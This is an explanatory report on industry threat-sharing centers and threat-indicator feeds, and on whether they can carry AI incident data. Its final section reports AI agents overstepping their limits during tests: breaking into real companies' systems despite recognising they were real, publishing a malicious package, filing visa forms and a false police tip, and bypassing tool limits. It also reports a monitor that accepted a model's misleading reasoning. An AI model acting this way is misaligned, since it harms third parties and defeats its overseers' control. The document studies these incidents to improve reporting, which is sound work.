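# Information sharing and analysis centers and the Traffic Light Protocol as channels for AI incident data

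## What threat-sharing centers do and which AI incidents have no attacker

An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) is a member organization, usually for one industry, that collects and analyzes information about security threats and shares it with its members. The banking, electricity and technology industries each have one. Competitors use these centers to warn each other, in confidence, of attacks on their computer systems. Many mark their warnings with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels that specify how widely recipients may share the information. In July 2025 the US government proposed an ISAC for artificial intelligence, the AI-ISAC.

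AI systems come under attack, but they can also fail when nobody attacks them. For example, a chatbot might encourage a troubled user's delusions, or an AI agent (a system that can take actions by itself, such as running programs or sending messages) might do something outside its task without anyone telling it to. The founders of the first ISACs did not have these kinds of failures in mind.

### Why companies began to pool attack data

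An intruder whose method worked on one company will often try it on the next, so what the first victim learns is useful to everyone else. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, built its information-sharing guidance around this fact, according to Route Fifty's *NIST drafts cyber threat info sharing guidance* (2014).

In the late 1990s, power, banking and telephone networks had come to depend on computers and on each other. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructures* describes a fear in Washington of attacks by anyone from "mischievous teenage hackers" to the "information warriors" of foreign states. President Clinton responded on May 22, 1998 with *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (PDD-63). He wanted the country to be able to protect its critical infrastructure within five years, preferably without new regulation,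 and with companies taking part voluntarily.

One of the means was a "private sector information sharing and analysis center". Clinton told officials to encourage infrastructure owners to create the center and left its design to the owners. It could gather reports from companies, analyze them, remove sensitive details and send the results to industry and to a new warning center at the FBI. Clinton suggested the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a possible model, under which the center would have technical expertise but no power to regulate or police. It would also compile baseline statistics and keep a library of past data. The directive also ordered studies of problems that such sharing might raise, including legal liability and the protection of trade secrets.

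The model for these centers came from disease control, which deals mostly with harm that has no culprit. PDD-63 (1998) also listed equipment failure, human error and weather among the dangers to infrastructure, along with physical and cyber attacks, so on paper a center could have tracked breakdowns as well as attacks. But the national goal that Clinton set was protection from "intentional acts", and practice narrowed the scope further. The Congressional Research Service (2002) noted that the directive called for protection from both man-made and natural events, while implementation focused on the cyber side.

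Clinton had written of a single center, but the government asked each critical sector to set up its own. Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers launched the first, the Financial Services ISAC (FS-ISAC), in October 1999, according to Security Boulevard's *FS-ISAC at Twenty*. Nineteen technology companies then formed the IT-ISAC to exchange information about weaknesses in their own products. InternetNews' *Tech Companies Form Internet Security Center* treated it as surprising that competitors would join together, Microsoft with Oracle and Cisco with Nortel. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the centers also took on physical threats, according to FS-ISAC. A coordinating body, the National Council of ISACs, followed in 2003 and now has 28 member organizations.

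In February 2015 President Obama issued an executive order telling the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to encourage "information sharing and analysis organizations", or ISAOs (Federal Register, 2015). These may form around a sector, a region "or any other affinity", including a response to one emerging threat. They may be nonprofit or for-profit, with public members, private members or both. The White House's *FACT SHEET* on the order explained that a single company that passes warnings among its customers could qualify, and existing ISACs could also count as ISAOs. A group of AI developers could therefore form an ISAO without a new legal category, though the order's subject was still "cybersecurity risks and incidents".

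### The parts of an ISAC

FS-ISAC, one of the best documented centers, has more than 5,000 member firms in 75 countries, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2026). Members send in what they see on their own networks, and staff analysts add context and circulate the result. Some of it goes out as security advisories, short notes on how to fix a current problem. When a serious incident becomes public, FS-ISAC holds a call within hours so members can hear from people with first-hand knowledge and get advice on limiting the damage.

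Committees of experts from FS-ISAC's members set a threat level for each region. In 2025 the level stayed at "Guarded" except for a brief rise to "Elevated" in two regions because of a hacking group called Scattered Spider and hostilities in the Middle East. Much of FS-ISAC's other work is holding meetings. About 5,000 people attended its events in person that year and about 68,000 attended online. Working groups of members wrote more than 20 public guides. FS-ISAC also formed partnerships with public-private bodies in Canada and Britain.

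Other ISACs are broadly similar. Most run a 24-hour service for warnings and incident reports, and they are typically nonprofits, according to the National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs*. Their operations centers hold daily and weekly calls with one another, and the council and its members work with federal agencies. The council describes the field as cyber and physical security threats "and other hazards", which could include incidents with no attacker.

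FS-ISAC's own success stories give a fair idea of what threat sharing does best. After reading two FS-ISAC reports about North Koreans fraudulently seeking jobs as IT workers, a member firm identified a threat actor who had applied for 12 technical positions there. Another member learned from FS-ISAC about a data breach at an outside company and had acted on the information by the time the press reported it. These anecdotes are promotional and don't show how often such cases occur. In both, one party's bad experience helped another because the same culprit, or the same compromised supplier, threatened both.

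An ISAC mostly shares information, which differs from reporting an incident to the authorities. NIST's workshop slides *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describe information sharing as a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, aimed at prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a designated government body that a qualifying event has occurred.

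### The vocabulary of attacks

ISAC members use terms that developed around the idea of an attacker. An *indicator of compromise* is a technical trace of an attack that others can search for in their own systems. It might be the address of a server the intruder used, or a file hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. According to NIST (2017), indicators can show that an attack is coming, is under way or may already have succeeded. *Tactics, techniques and procedures* describe how an attacker behaves, such as what kind of email they use to get in and what they do once inside. A *vulnerability* is a weakness in software, equipment or procedure that an attacker could exploit, whether or not anyone has done so yet.

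NIST counts indicators, techniques and suggested countermeasures as cyber threat information. The IT-ISAC describes its purpose in similar terms. Its article *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that defenders cannot protect themselves at scale without understanding adversaries and sharing their techniques and indicators. The article treats AI as another tool for attackers.

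*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) takes its definition of a cybersecurity incident from a 2014 federal statute. An occurrence qualifies if it jeopardizes, "without lawful authority", the integrity, confidentiality or availability of information or of an information system. It also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law, security policies, security procedures or acceptable use policies.

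That wording does not require an attacker, but all seven examples of incidents that Nelson and colleagues give involve one, such as someone flooding a website with traffic, deploying ransomware or stealing credentials. The US Government Accountability Office is more explicit about accidents. In a passage quoted by Control Global, it defines a cyber incident as an event that harms security or breaks policy "whether resulting from malicious activity or not". The same article cites the global outage of Microsoft systems in July 2024, which was caused by an update from the security company CrowdStrike rather than an attack.

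### When the AI system is the source

In October 2026, three US agencies gave one kind of AI failure its own name in voluntary joint guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The agencies were NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS. The guidance is mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, and it includes some advice on reporting.

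A *control incident*, in the agencies' definition, occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These are limits, explicit or implicit, that the operator set to define the task or keep it under human oversight. The incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it counts even if nobody outside the organization is affected. The NSA (2026) used looser wording in its press release, which describes actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that slipped out of a test environment and touched nothing beyond it would clearly fall under the joint definition, which is the one to go by, but perhaps not under the press release's wording.

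An action is "uninstructed" when neither the operator nor any adversary directed the agent to take it. The agencies therefore set aside *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides commands in material that the agent will read, such as a web page, and the agent obeys them. They also set aside models with a deliberate backdoor, meaning models that somebody has secretly altered to misbehave. In both cases, they do not treat the resulting actions as the primary cause of a control incident. As Hoefer (2026) observes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, an attack of this kind and an unprompted breach can produce similar headlines, but only in an attack is someone trying to make the system misbehave. Other companies can look out for the text planted in a prompt injection and the person who planted it, whereas investigators of an uninstructed action have to look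 at the model, its task and the operator's own controls.

The agencies describe an AI system as the source of a control incident, and a system or the information in it as the target of a cybersecurity incident. An agent that breaks into another company's network without direction causes both a control incident for its operator and a cybersecurity incident for the other company. But an agent can also breach its limits without attacking any computer. It might move machinery in ways that nobody authorized, contact outsiders or make payments without permission.

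The boundary is not always clear, and two careful companies could classify the same event differently. An agent's violation of its operator's security policy seems to also meet the statutory definition of a cybersecurity incident, which includes policy violations. But the phrase "without lawful authority" is hard to apply to an agent that did damage using access its operator had given it. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing incident definitions do not fit an authorized agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026).

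The agencies also define a control *near-miss* as an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, a firewall that happened to be in place might block an agent's attempt to make a forbidden connection. Near-misses can expose gaps in an operator's safeguards before those gaps cause harm. Hoefer argues for collecting them because they can reveal recurring near-failures, whereas an accident shows a single failure.

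### Failures within the assigned task

A control incident requires a breach of the operator's limits, and much AI harm involves none. For example, a health chatbot might do its job by answering a patient's question but give a dangerously wrong answer. The agencies do not discuss such a case, but their definition appears to exclude it. The policies that matter under the definition are those that set the scope of the task or secure human oversight. Bad advice given in the course of the task violates neither kind, even if every operator has an implicit policy against harmful advice.

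An earlier NIST scheme was wider. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, proposed two categories at a workshop in May 2026. "AI under attack" covered events such as model theft and prompt injection. "Misuse or malfunction" covered harm that results from the use or failure of an AI system in other ways. Their examples of malfunction included:

- hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact;
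- reward hacking, in which a model meets the letter of a scoring rule without doing what the rule was for;
- flattery that encourages a user's delusions or self-harm;
- operational failures in settings such as critical infrastructure.

NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin on the workshop's findings, keeps the same broad division and lists incident information sharing as an area for further work.

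In misuse, the AI system is a source of harm, but there is also an adversary, such as a criminal who uses a model to help with a weapon. Whether the AI system is the source or the target of harm is therefore a separate question from whether anyone meant harm. A *non-adversarial incident* is any AI failure that nobody intended or provoked. Control incidents are one kind, and harmful advice within the assigned task is another.

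| Event | Is there an adversary? | Cybersecurity incident? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak data | Yes | Yes | No, the attacker instructed it |
| A criminal gets a model's help with a weapon | Yes | At most as a breach of use policy | No |
| An agent breaks into another company's network unprompted | No | Yes, for that company | Yes |
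| An agent makes an unauthorized payment unprompted | No | Not necessarily | Yes |
| A chatbot encourages a user's delusions | No | No | No |

*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) cites a 2021 analysis of 169 AI incidents that the media had reported since 1988, 95% of which involved no attacker. The share could be quite different now, because the analysis predates today's chatbots and agents, and because victims of an attack may keep quiet about it while a discriminatory algorithm makes the news. Even a much lower share would leave many failures that match none of the ISACs' usual categories, since they involve no intruder's server to block and no hostile group to track. The company with the most to tell is also often the one whose own product or controls failed. It is unclear whether a confidential channel built for attacks can carry lessons from these failures.

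## How a shared threat indicator protects other members

The security and law publication Lawfare compares threat sharing to a neighborhood watch, in which neighbors look out for suspicious activity and tell each other about it. Companies use software to do much of this. But a warning must still pass through several steps before it protects anyone, and it can fail at any of them.

### From the first victim to the next

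Suppose a bank employee opens an email attachment that installs a program, and the program connects to the attacker's server. The bank's firewall, which filters traffic in and out of the network, logs the connection along with millions of harmless ones. The security staff have to work out which records show an attack. Finding the most relevant signals, and not just the most obvious, takes resources and expertise, according to *A different cup of TI?*, a study of commercial threat intelligence (information about attackers) by Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020). A bank with neither the resources nor the expertise may never notice the intrusion, so it can't warn anyone else.

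Once the staff understand what happened, they extract indicators of compromise from the records. These might be the server's address, the sender's web domain and the attachment's file hash. Every copy of a file produces the same hash, but if the attacker changes the file even slightly, the hash no longer matches. Victims can also list harmless files by mistake. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues examined threat feeds, which are regularly updated lists of indicators, and found the hashes of ordinary programs such as the Windows calculator among the supposedly malicious files. Malware can inject itself into a legitimate program, so a victim may blame the program. Such errors made up under 1% of the hashes in every feed.

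Next, the bank or an analyst at its ISAC puts the indicators into a format that other companies' software can read. This is usually STIX (Structured Threat Information eXpression), which DHS developed with the nonprofit MITRE. *Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a typical STIX record. It contains the address of a server that controls a piece of malware, the malware's name, a time stamp and the name of the organization that produced it. The record also contains a detection rule that a recipient can load into network-monitoring software, which then raises an alert when a computer contacts the address.

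Few records are that complete. Jin and colleagues collected about six million STIX objects from ten public sources, and only 0.09% of the indicators included a detection rule. More than half of the indicators held their information as narrative text, which someone has to read and convert before a machine can use it. STIX has fields for attackers, their techniques and the links between them, but producers mostly leave these empty. Malware hashes and web addresses made up more than 90% of the data.

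STIX describes a threat, and a second standard, TAXII (Trusted Automated eXchange of Indicator Information), carries the description from one organization to another. An ISAC can put records in a TAXII "collection" for members' software to fetch, or push them to subscribers through a "channel". Some groups instead use MISP, an open-source sharing platform with its own data format. Both sides need compatible software, which they often lack. A TAXII server cannot serve both the older and the newer version of STIX. According to the DHS inspector general's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), uneven support from software vendors keeps federal agencies from loading shared indicators into their security tools.

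Before a record goes out, analysts may check that the address is malicious, remove duplicates, link the attack to earlier ones and suggest countermeasures. CISA automates part of this work in Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS), a free service that companies and government agencies use to exchange indicators. Software screens each submission for personal information and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. CISA also removes the submitter's name and attaches an "opinion score", which recipients can use to filter out weaker indicators.

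Strict checking can exclude the newest threats, because they are the hardest to confirm. In March 2020, volunteers founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to share data on pandemic-themed attacks. To keep false alarms off its public blocklist, the coalition checked each submitted web domain on VirusTotal, a service that combines the verdicts of dozens of security products. The coalition automatically listed a domain if ten or more products flagged it and dropped it if fewer than four did, which favored threats that much of the industry already knew about. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues found in *Helping hands* (2022) that only about 5% of the domains members submitted through the coalition's main sharing platform made it onto the list.

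A member's software receives the record and compares it with the member's own traffic and files. It can search old logs for signs that the attacker has already broken in, or block the address from then on. Automatic blocking is the fastest but riskiest response. The feeds that Li and colleagues studied included addresses belonging to GitHub, Dropbox and Bing, so a company that blocked every listed address would have cut its staff off from widely used services. Many companies therefore have an analyst check each match, which takes time. The head of security operations at an internet provider told Bouwman, Griffioen and their co-authors that one commercial source had "a negative value" because its alarms were mostly false.

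The recipient also has to decide which indicators to load and how long to keep them. An address that an attacker used last month may now belong to someone harmless. Some feeds remove entries after 30 or 90 days, while others leave the choice to the recipient. According to DHS OIG, AIS participants told CISA that the number of indicators was less of a problem than picking out the ones relevant to their sector. Some of the participants' security devices have little storage, so an uncategorized list of millions of indicators is of limited use to them.

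### When a warning can help

Even a correct indicator protects other members only if the attacker reuses the same tools against many targets, a machine can recognize the trace, and the recipient can act on it at once.

A warning can help fewer members the later it takes effect. In a hypothetical campaign that hits 20 members of an ISAC over ten days, two a day, a warning at the end of day 2 can reach 16 members before they are hit, but one at the end of day 9 can reach only two. A warning that takes effect at the end of day *t* can help at most 20 − 2*t* members.

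Suppose the warning goes out at the end of day 2, but members need three days to check it and update their defenses. It takes effect at the end of day 5, when only ten members are left to protect. If the attacker uses a new server against five of them, the indicator matches only the other five attacks. If one of those five members never loads the indicator, the warning protects only four of the sixteen members that could have benefited, even though most of the sixteen handled it competently.

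Real campaigns can be much shorter than ten days. Jin and colleagues cite research in which 54% of malware samples were active for only 24 hours, and note that many spam domains last about a day. Some infrastructure lasts longer. When Li and colleagues compared feeds from 2016 and 2018, three feeds of malware servers had more than 40% of their entries in common with the earlier period. Attackers may have kept the same servers for two years, or nobody may have removed old entries from the lists. Feeds of botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, had almost nothing in common with their earlier versions.

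The conditions also conflict, because the indicators that software matches easily, such as hashes and addresses, are easy for attackers to change. An attacker's techniques tend to last longer, but they are harder to turn into a rule, and a person usually has to interpret them. Sharing may still help when an attacker switches tools, since new tools take time and money. Bouwman, Griffioen and their co-authors quote an executive at the security company CrowdStrike who said that an attacker detected on one machine has to scrap all of its infrastructure. That is a vendor's sales argument, and it assumes that the other targets learn of the detection and can act on it.

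The protection from a shared threat indicator depends on there being an attacker's tools to look for, so a report of an AI failure without an attacker has to contain other information.

### What measurements of threat feeds found

Researchers have mostly studied threat feeds they could download or buy. In 2019 Li and colleagues published one of the broadest comparisons, which covered 47 feeds of IP addresses and eight of file hashes over almost eight months. Their sources included public blocklists, commercial services and Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed platform on which hundreds of companies shared data.

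To estimate how much the feeds missed, they used a "network telescope", a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses. Since almost nobody has a legitimate reason to contact these addresses, most of the traffic comes from computers scanning the internet, often for weaknesses. Over three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses, and all the scanning feeds together contained 1.7% of them. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 of the telescope's addresses in a day, the feeds covered only around 10%.

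The feeds may be more useful in practice than these figures suggest. Much internet scanning is indiscriminate and fairly harmless, and a company would rather know about one server that targets its industry than about thousands of random scanners. But these feeds were supposed to list scanners, and even a customer who subscribed to all of them would have missed nearly everything the telescope detected.

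The feeds also overlapped little. Among addresses that feeds associated with scanning, 73% appeared in only one feed. For malware servers, botnets, spam and attempts to exploit software weaknesses, the share was over 97%. One explanation is that there are so many malicious addresses that each feed contains only a small sample. Another is that different companies face different attackers.

Commercial services, whose top providers charge roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year, had the same problem. Bouwman, Griffioen and their co-authors got access to two leading vendors' data through an intern at a customer's offices. Both vendors claimed to track the same 22 hacking groups, but on average only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators for a group appeared in both vendors' data, depending on the type of indicator.

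Low overlap is a reason to share indicators, but also a reason to doubt that sharing helps. If each member sees a different part of the threat, pooling what they know should give everyone a fuller picture. But if an indicator that one member finds rarely turns up at another, sharing it will rarely block anything. The feed data cannot distinguish these two possibilities, because a missing entry may mean either that the attacker never reached a member or that the member failed to notice.

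Jin and colleagues found that the speed of sharing depends on the kind of indicator. Public sources shared 72% of malicious web addresses on or before the day they appeared on VirusTotal. Malware hashes took much longer to appear. For WannaCry, ransomware that spread worldwide in 2017, the two sources that listed the hash of the first known sample did so 96 and 109 days after its detection. For Mirai, malware that hijacked cameras and other devices, the delays were 55 and 43 days. Both sources listed later variants sooner, after 10 to 50 days on average.

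In the toy campaign, any of these delays would have left nobody to warn. But WannaCry and Mirai are only two cases, and both were so famous that defenders could learn about them elsewhere. The two commercial vendors showed a similar lag, with one listing an indicator more than a month after the other on average. That average comes from only 44 indicators, because so few appeared in both sets. Li and colleagues found shorter delays for scanners, which most feeds listed one to three days after the telescope first detected them.

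ISACs may do better than these feeds. Jin and colleagues excluded 19 services because they were closed to outsiders or required payment, which would also rule out an ISAC's private exchanges. The ThreatExchange data show a possible advantage, as a large share of the indicators appeared there earlier than on the telescope or VirusTotal. Li and colleagues suggest that Facebook and its partners faced more targeted attacks and so saw them first. A team leader at an oil and gas company told Bouwman, Griffioen and their co-authors that the company often heard of threats earlier from others in its sector than from its paid providers.

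### A sharing community under observation

The COVID-19 coalition gave researchers a rare inside view of a sharing group. It was open to anyone and grew to more than 4,000 members within three months, so it was much less selective than an ISAC. Bouwman, Le Pochat and their co-authors joined openly as researchers and tracked what happened to the domains on its blocklist.

Other defenses had acted before the coalition on 58.4% of the listed domains. A registrar (a company that sells domain names) or a registry (which manages an ending such as ".com") had taken the domain down, or Google's Safe Browsing service had flagged it to browsers. The researchers visited 250 domains within four hours of their listing and found 71% already unavailable. The coalition had more to add for domains with pandemic-related names, where other defenses had acted first on only 25.1%. These domains were the coalition's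 original focus, but they made up less than 4% of the list.

The clearest effect came when Quad9, a free service that blocks malicious domains for its users, began to use the list on May 6, 2020. Before then, Quad9 had at times blocked as few as 30% of the listed domains. Afterward it blocked nearly all of them. The final step of the path worked at scale here because one recipient could act immediately for many users. The study did not measure how many of those users would otherwise have visited the domains, or what harm they would have suffered.

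The coalition also depended on ten users for 90% of the indicators on its members' main sharing platform, and on security companies for most of the entries on the blocklist.

### The decline of Automated Indicator Sharing

AIS grew out of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (the 2015 Act), which set up a voluntary process for companies and the government to share threat information. Besides indicators, participants exchange defensive measures such as detection rules. Figures from DHS OIG show how unsteady the service has been:

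| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The total collapsed in 2022 mainly because a federal agency that had shared about nine million items left AIS. It recovered in 2024 mainly because a private cybersecurity platform joined, supplying 89% of the items in AIS's public collection and 83% of those in its federal collection. Without that platform, the 2024 total would have been about 1.5 million. The totals add the collections together, so an indicator in two of them probably counts twice.

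An indicator protects only those who receive it, so participation matters. The Record reported that the inspector general blamed the decline partly on CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping organizations that produce data. CISA began work on such a strategy in September 2024. A year later, it still had no approved plan for AIS beyond the 2015 Act's scheduled expiry, though it told the inspector general that it did not intend to end the service soon. AIS cost about $1 million a month.

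Complaints about quality predate the decline. DHS OIG (2022) reviewed 2019 and 2020, when participation was growing, and found that CISA had made limited progress in improving the information it shared. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the review's conclusion that the information was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats". An earlier DHS OIG review attributed poor quality to a shortage of CISA staff, delays in receiving data standards and the small number of participants who shared anything. A rising count of indicators was therefore a poor sign of success even while participation was growing.

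The 2025 review was more positive, judging that CISA had promptly and adequately shared the 34 unclassified items in a sample from 2023 and 2024. But the review checked whether CISA had met its obligations under the Act, and the sample cannot show whether any of the items stopped an attack.

### Satisfied members and prevented losses

The participants who gave the inspector general feedback called AIS useful and effective for protecting their systems, but they were only 10 of the 135 approached, and none was a federal agency. Organizations that rely on a service are probably more likely to answer questions about it than those that have stopped paying attention.

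Interviews with customers of commercial threat intelligence suggest another reason for caution. Bouwman, Griffioen and their co-authors spoke to 14 security professionals, 11 in the Netherlands and three in Japan. These customers mostly valued sources that saved their analysts' time, which favored small, carefully selected lists with few false alarms. Earlier research had assumed that customers would judge a source by measures such as how many threats it covered. Few had any formal way of evaluating a source, and one manager described the process as "just a feeling of the analysts".

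That is a sensible way to run a busy team, but it could lead people to overrate a source. Analysts notice each false alarm because they have to deal with it, but an attack that a list omits may go unnoticed for months. A source can therefore satisfy its users while missing most of the attacks it is supposed to catch.

There is much less evidence that sharing reduces losses. None of the studies described here compares losses at companies that belong to a sharing group with losses at similar companies that don't. A simple comparison of members and non-members would mislead, because companies that join tend to have bigger security teams and may also attract more attackers. A fairer test would check whether members who received a warning early suffered fewer intrusions than members who received the same warning later. It would need records of who received each indicator, when their defenses began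 to use it and what it blocked. Li and colleagues similarly say that the most useful measure of a threat feed would be its effect on a company's exposure to risk, but that researchers would need deep access to the company's operations to calculate it.

Measurements of feeds may also understate the value of ISACs, which do more than circulate indicators. Nine of the 14 professionals used threat intelligence to stay generally aware of the dangers facing their organization, and all 14 valued context that helped them understand an event. Some said that written reports or being able to question a vendor's analysts mattered more to them than the indicators. An ISAC's advisories and member calls serve similar purposes. They are slower than an automatic block and their effect is even harder to measure, but they don't require a trace that a machine can match.

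## What an incident report needs when the model itself caused the problem

In 2026 several AI developers disclosed that their models had acted on real companies and government websites without anyone directing them to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the most detail. These are a company's accounts of its own failures, but they are complete enough to show what another developer would need to know and how little of it fits in a report designed for attacks.

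### Models that broke into real systems during tests

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to retrieve secret information, called the flag. The test network is normally sealed off from the internet.

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped such a network through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic began the search on July 23, stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day, and had found three incidents by the next day. In each, a different Claude model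 had entered the systems of an outside organization. The earliest incident dated from April. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach at first had not noticed the intrusions.

The instructions in these tests told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. The test environment, built by an outside company called Irregular, actually had a working internet connection. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

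In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web domain. Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the simulated target, found the real company instead and broke into it in four runs, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it carried on. In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. A third model, an internal research version, scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

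The search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR, an independent evaluation group. The company then widened the search to about 481 million records. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those and found no other case as severe.

On July 30, Anthropic called the incidents closer to "a harness and operational failure" than a failure of the models' alignment (a harness is the software that runs a model and carries out its actions). In September, it put more of the blame on the models. It said they had shown biased reasoning, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. It also admitted relying too heavily on what the models had written about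 their own beliefs. Anthropic still thought the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been sealed as intended, so a report with room for only one cause would have left out part of the explanation.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of the institute's tests. In that case the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Other developers would need to know this, because closing an accidental gap would not have prevented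 the incident.

### A visa form and a police tip

The cases Anthropic disclosed in October did not involve a hacking exercise. In one, a Claude model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it there, according to Hoefer. It did this 20 times, once in May and 19 times in August. All the applications were for nonimmigrant visas, and none had been processed when reviewers found them in test records, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic told US officials in early October.

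Anthropic published the case alongside several other kinds of behavior. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web-fetching tool. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic judged that these other cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

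In the police case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page concerned an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators.

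Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay unacceptable. ABC News reported that the model's instructions banned logins, new accounts, purchases, the entry of personal data and any "destructive" submission, but did not ban submitting forms. Whether the tip counts as a control incident therefore depends on a limit the instructions left unstated, since few operators would think to forbid false witness statements, though almost none would accept one.

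Both cases ended with an unwanted form on a government website, but the visa case involved a broken test page and the police case involved a gap in the instructions. Fixing the test pages would not prevent an incident like the police case.

| Case | When it happened | When the developer found it | When affected parties heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three test break-ins | From April 2026 | July 24 | From July 27 |
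| Fourth test break-in | January 2026 | August | By September 9 |
| Visa applications | May and August 2026 | After the August filings | Early October |
| Police tip | July 18, 2026 | September 28 | October 7 |

Anthropic found all of these incidents by going through old records. The closest thing to a live alarm came from PyPI, whose security systems automatically removed the malicious package. The outside organizations could not be expected to recognize a failed AI test. For example, an incomplete visa application probably looked like any other to the State Department.

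### The visa case as a threat report

An ISAC analyst entering the visa case in a standard threat report would first have trouble filling in the actor field. When Anthropic (2026) reported in September on criminals and governments misusing its models, it could list suspected state-sponsored groups, commercial spyware vendors and fraudsters as actors, but nobody was behind the visa applications. The analyst could enter Anthropic, but other members have no reason to defend themselves against a company that was trying to run a test.

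The report also has a field for a malicious address or file. The main web address in the case belongs to the State Department, and a member whose software automatically blocked it would lose access to the government's visa forms. The analyst could list the addresses that Anthropic's test traffic came from. That might help the department find more false applications, but it would not help Google or OpenAI find out whether their models do the same thing.

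The next item is the campaign, a series of attacks with a common purpose. Twenty filings between May and August slightly resemble one, but they shared a faulty test rather than a purpose, and knowing about the first 19 would not help anyone predict an attacker's next target. The analyst could still enter the dates, the affected department and a short plain-text description, but the report would be almost useless to another developer, even though it was accurate.

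What that developer needs is mostly information that a threat report has no standard place for:

| Missing field | In the visa case | What another developer could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A Claude model other than Haiku 4.5 | Check whether it uses the same model |
| Surrounding software | The program that set the task and carried out the model's actions | Look for the same program or design in its own tests |
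| Tools and permissions | Access to live websites, including the ability to submit forms | Find its own agents with similar access |
| Instructions | Fill out a practice copy of the form | See whether a rule was missing or the model ignored it |
| Environment fault | The practice form did not load, and the real one was within reach | Search for broken test pages |
| Action log | Records of the test runs | Find the step at which the model left the practice site |
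| Monitoring | No safeguard blocked the filings, and reviewers found them later | Check whether its own monitors would react |
| Time to detection | At least two months for the first application | Decide how far back to search |

In voluntary guidance from October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and any restrictions, and to limit network access, where possible to a strict list of approved sites. An incident report could note which of these precautions were missing. The agencies also ask operators to keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agent did and analyze the root cause, according to Hoefer.

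The log is the most important of these fields and the hardest to use. The runs behind the four break-ins each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The model's written reasoning is a convenient summary of such a run, but it can mislead. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read this reasoning after the fact would have caught the break-ins. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the monitor accepted the model's arguments that the environment was simulated. A report therefore needs to include the model's actions and the responses from other systems, so that readers can check the model's explanations against them.

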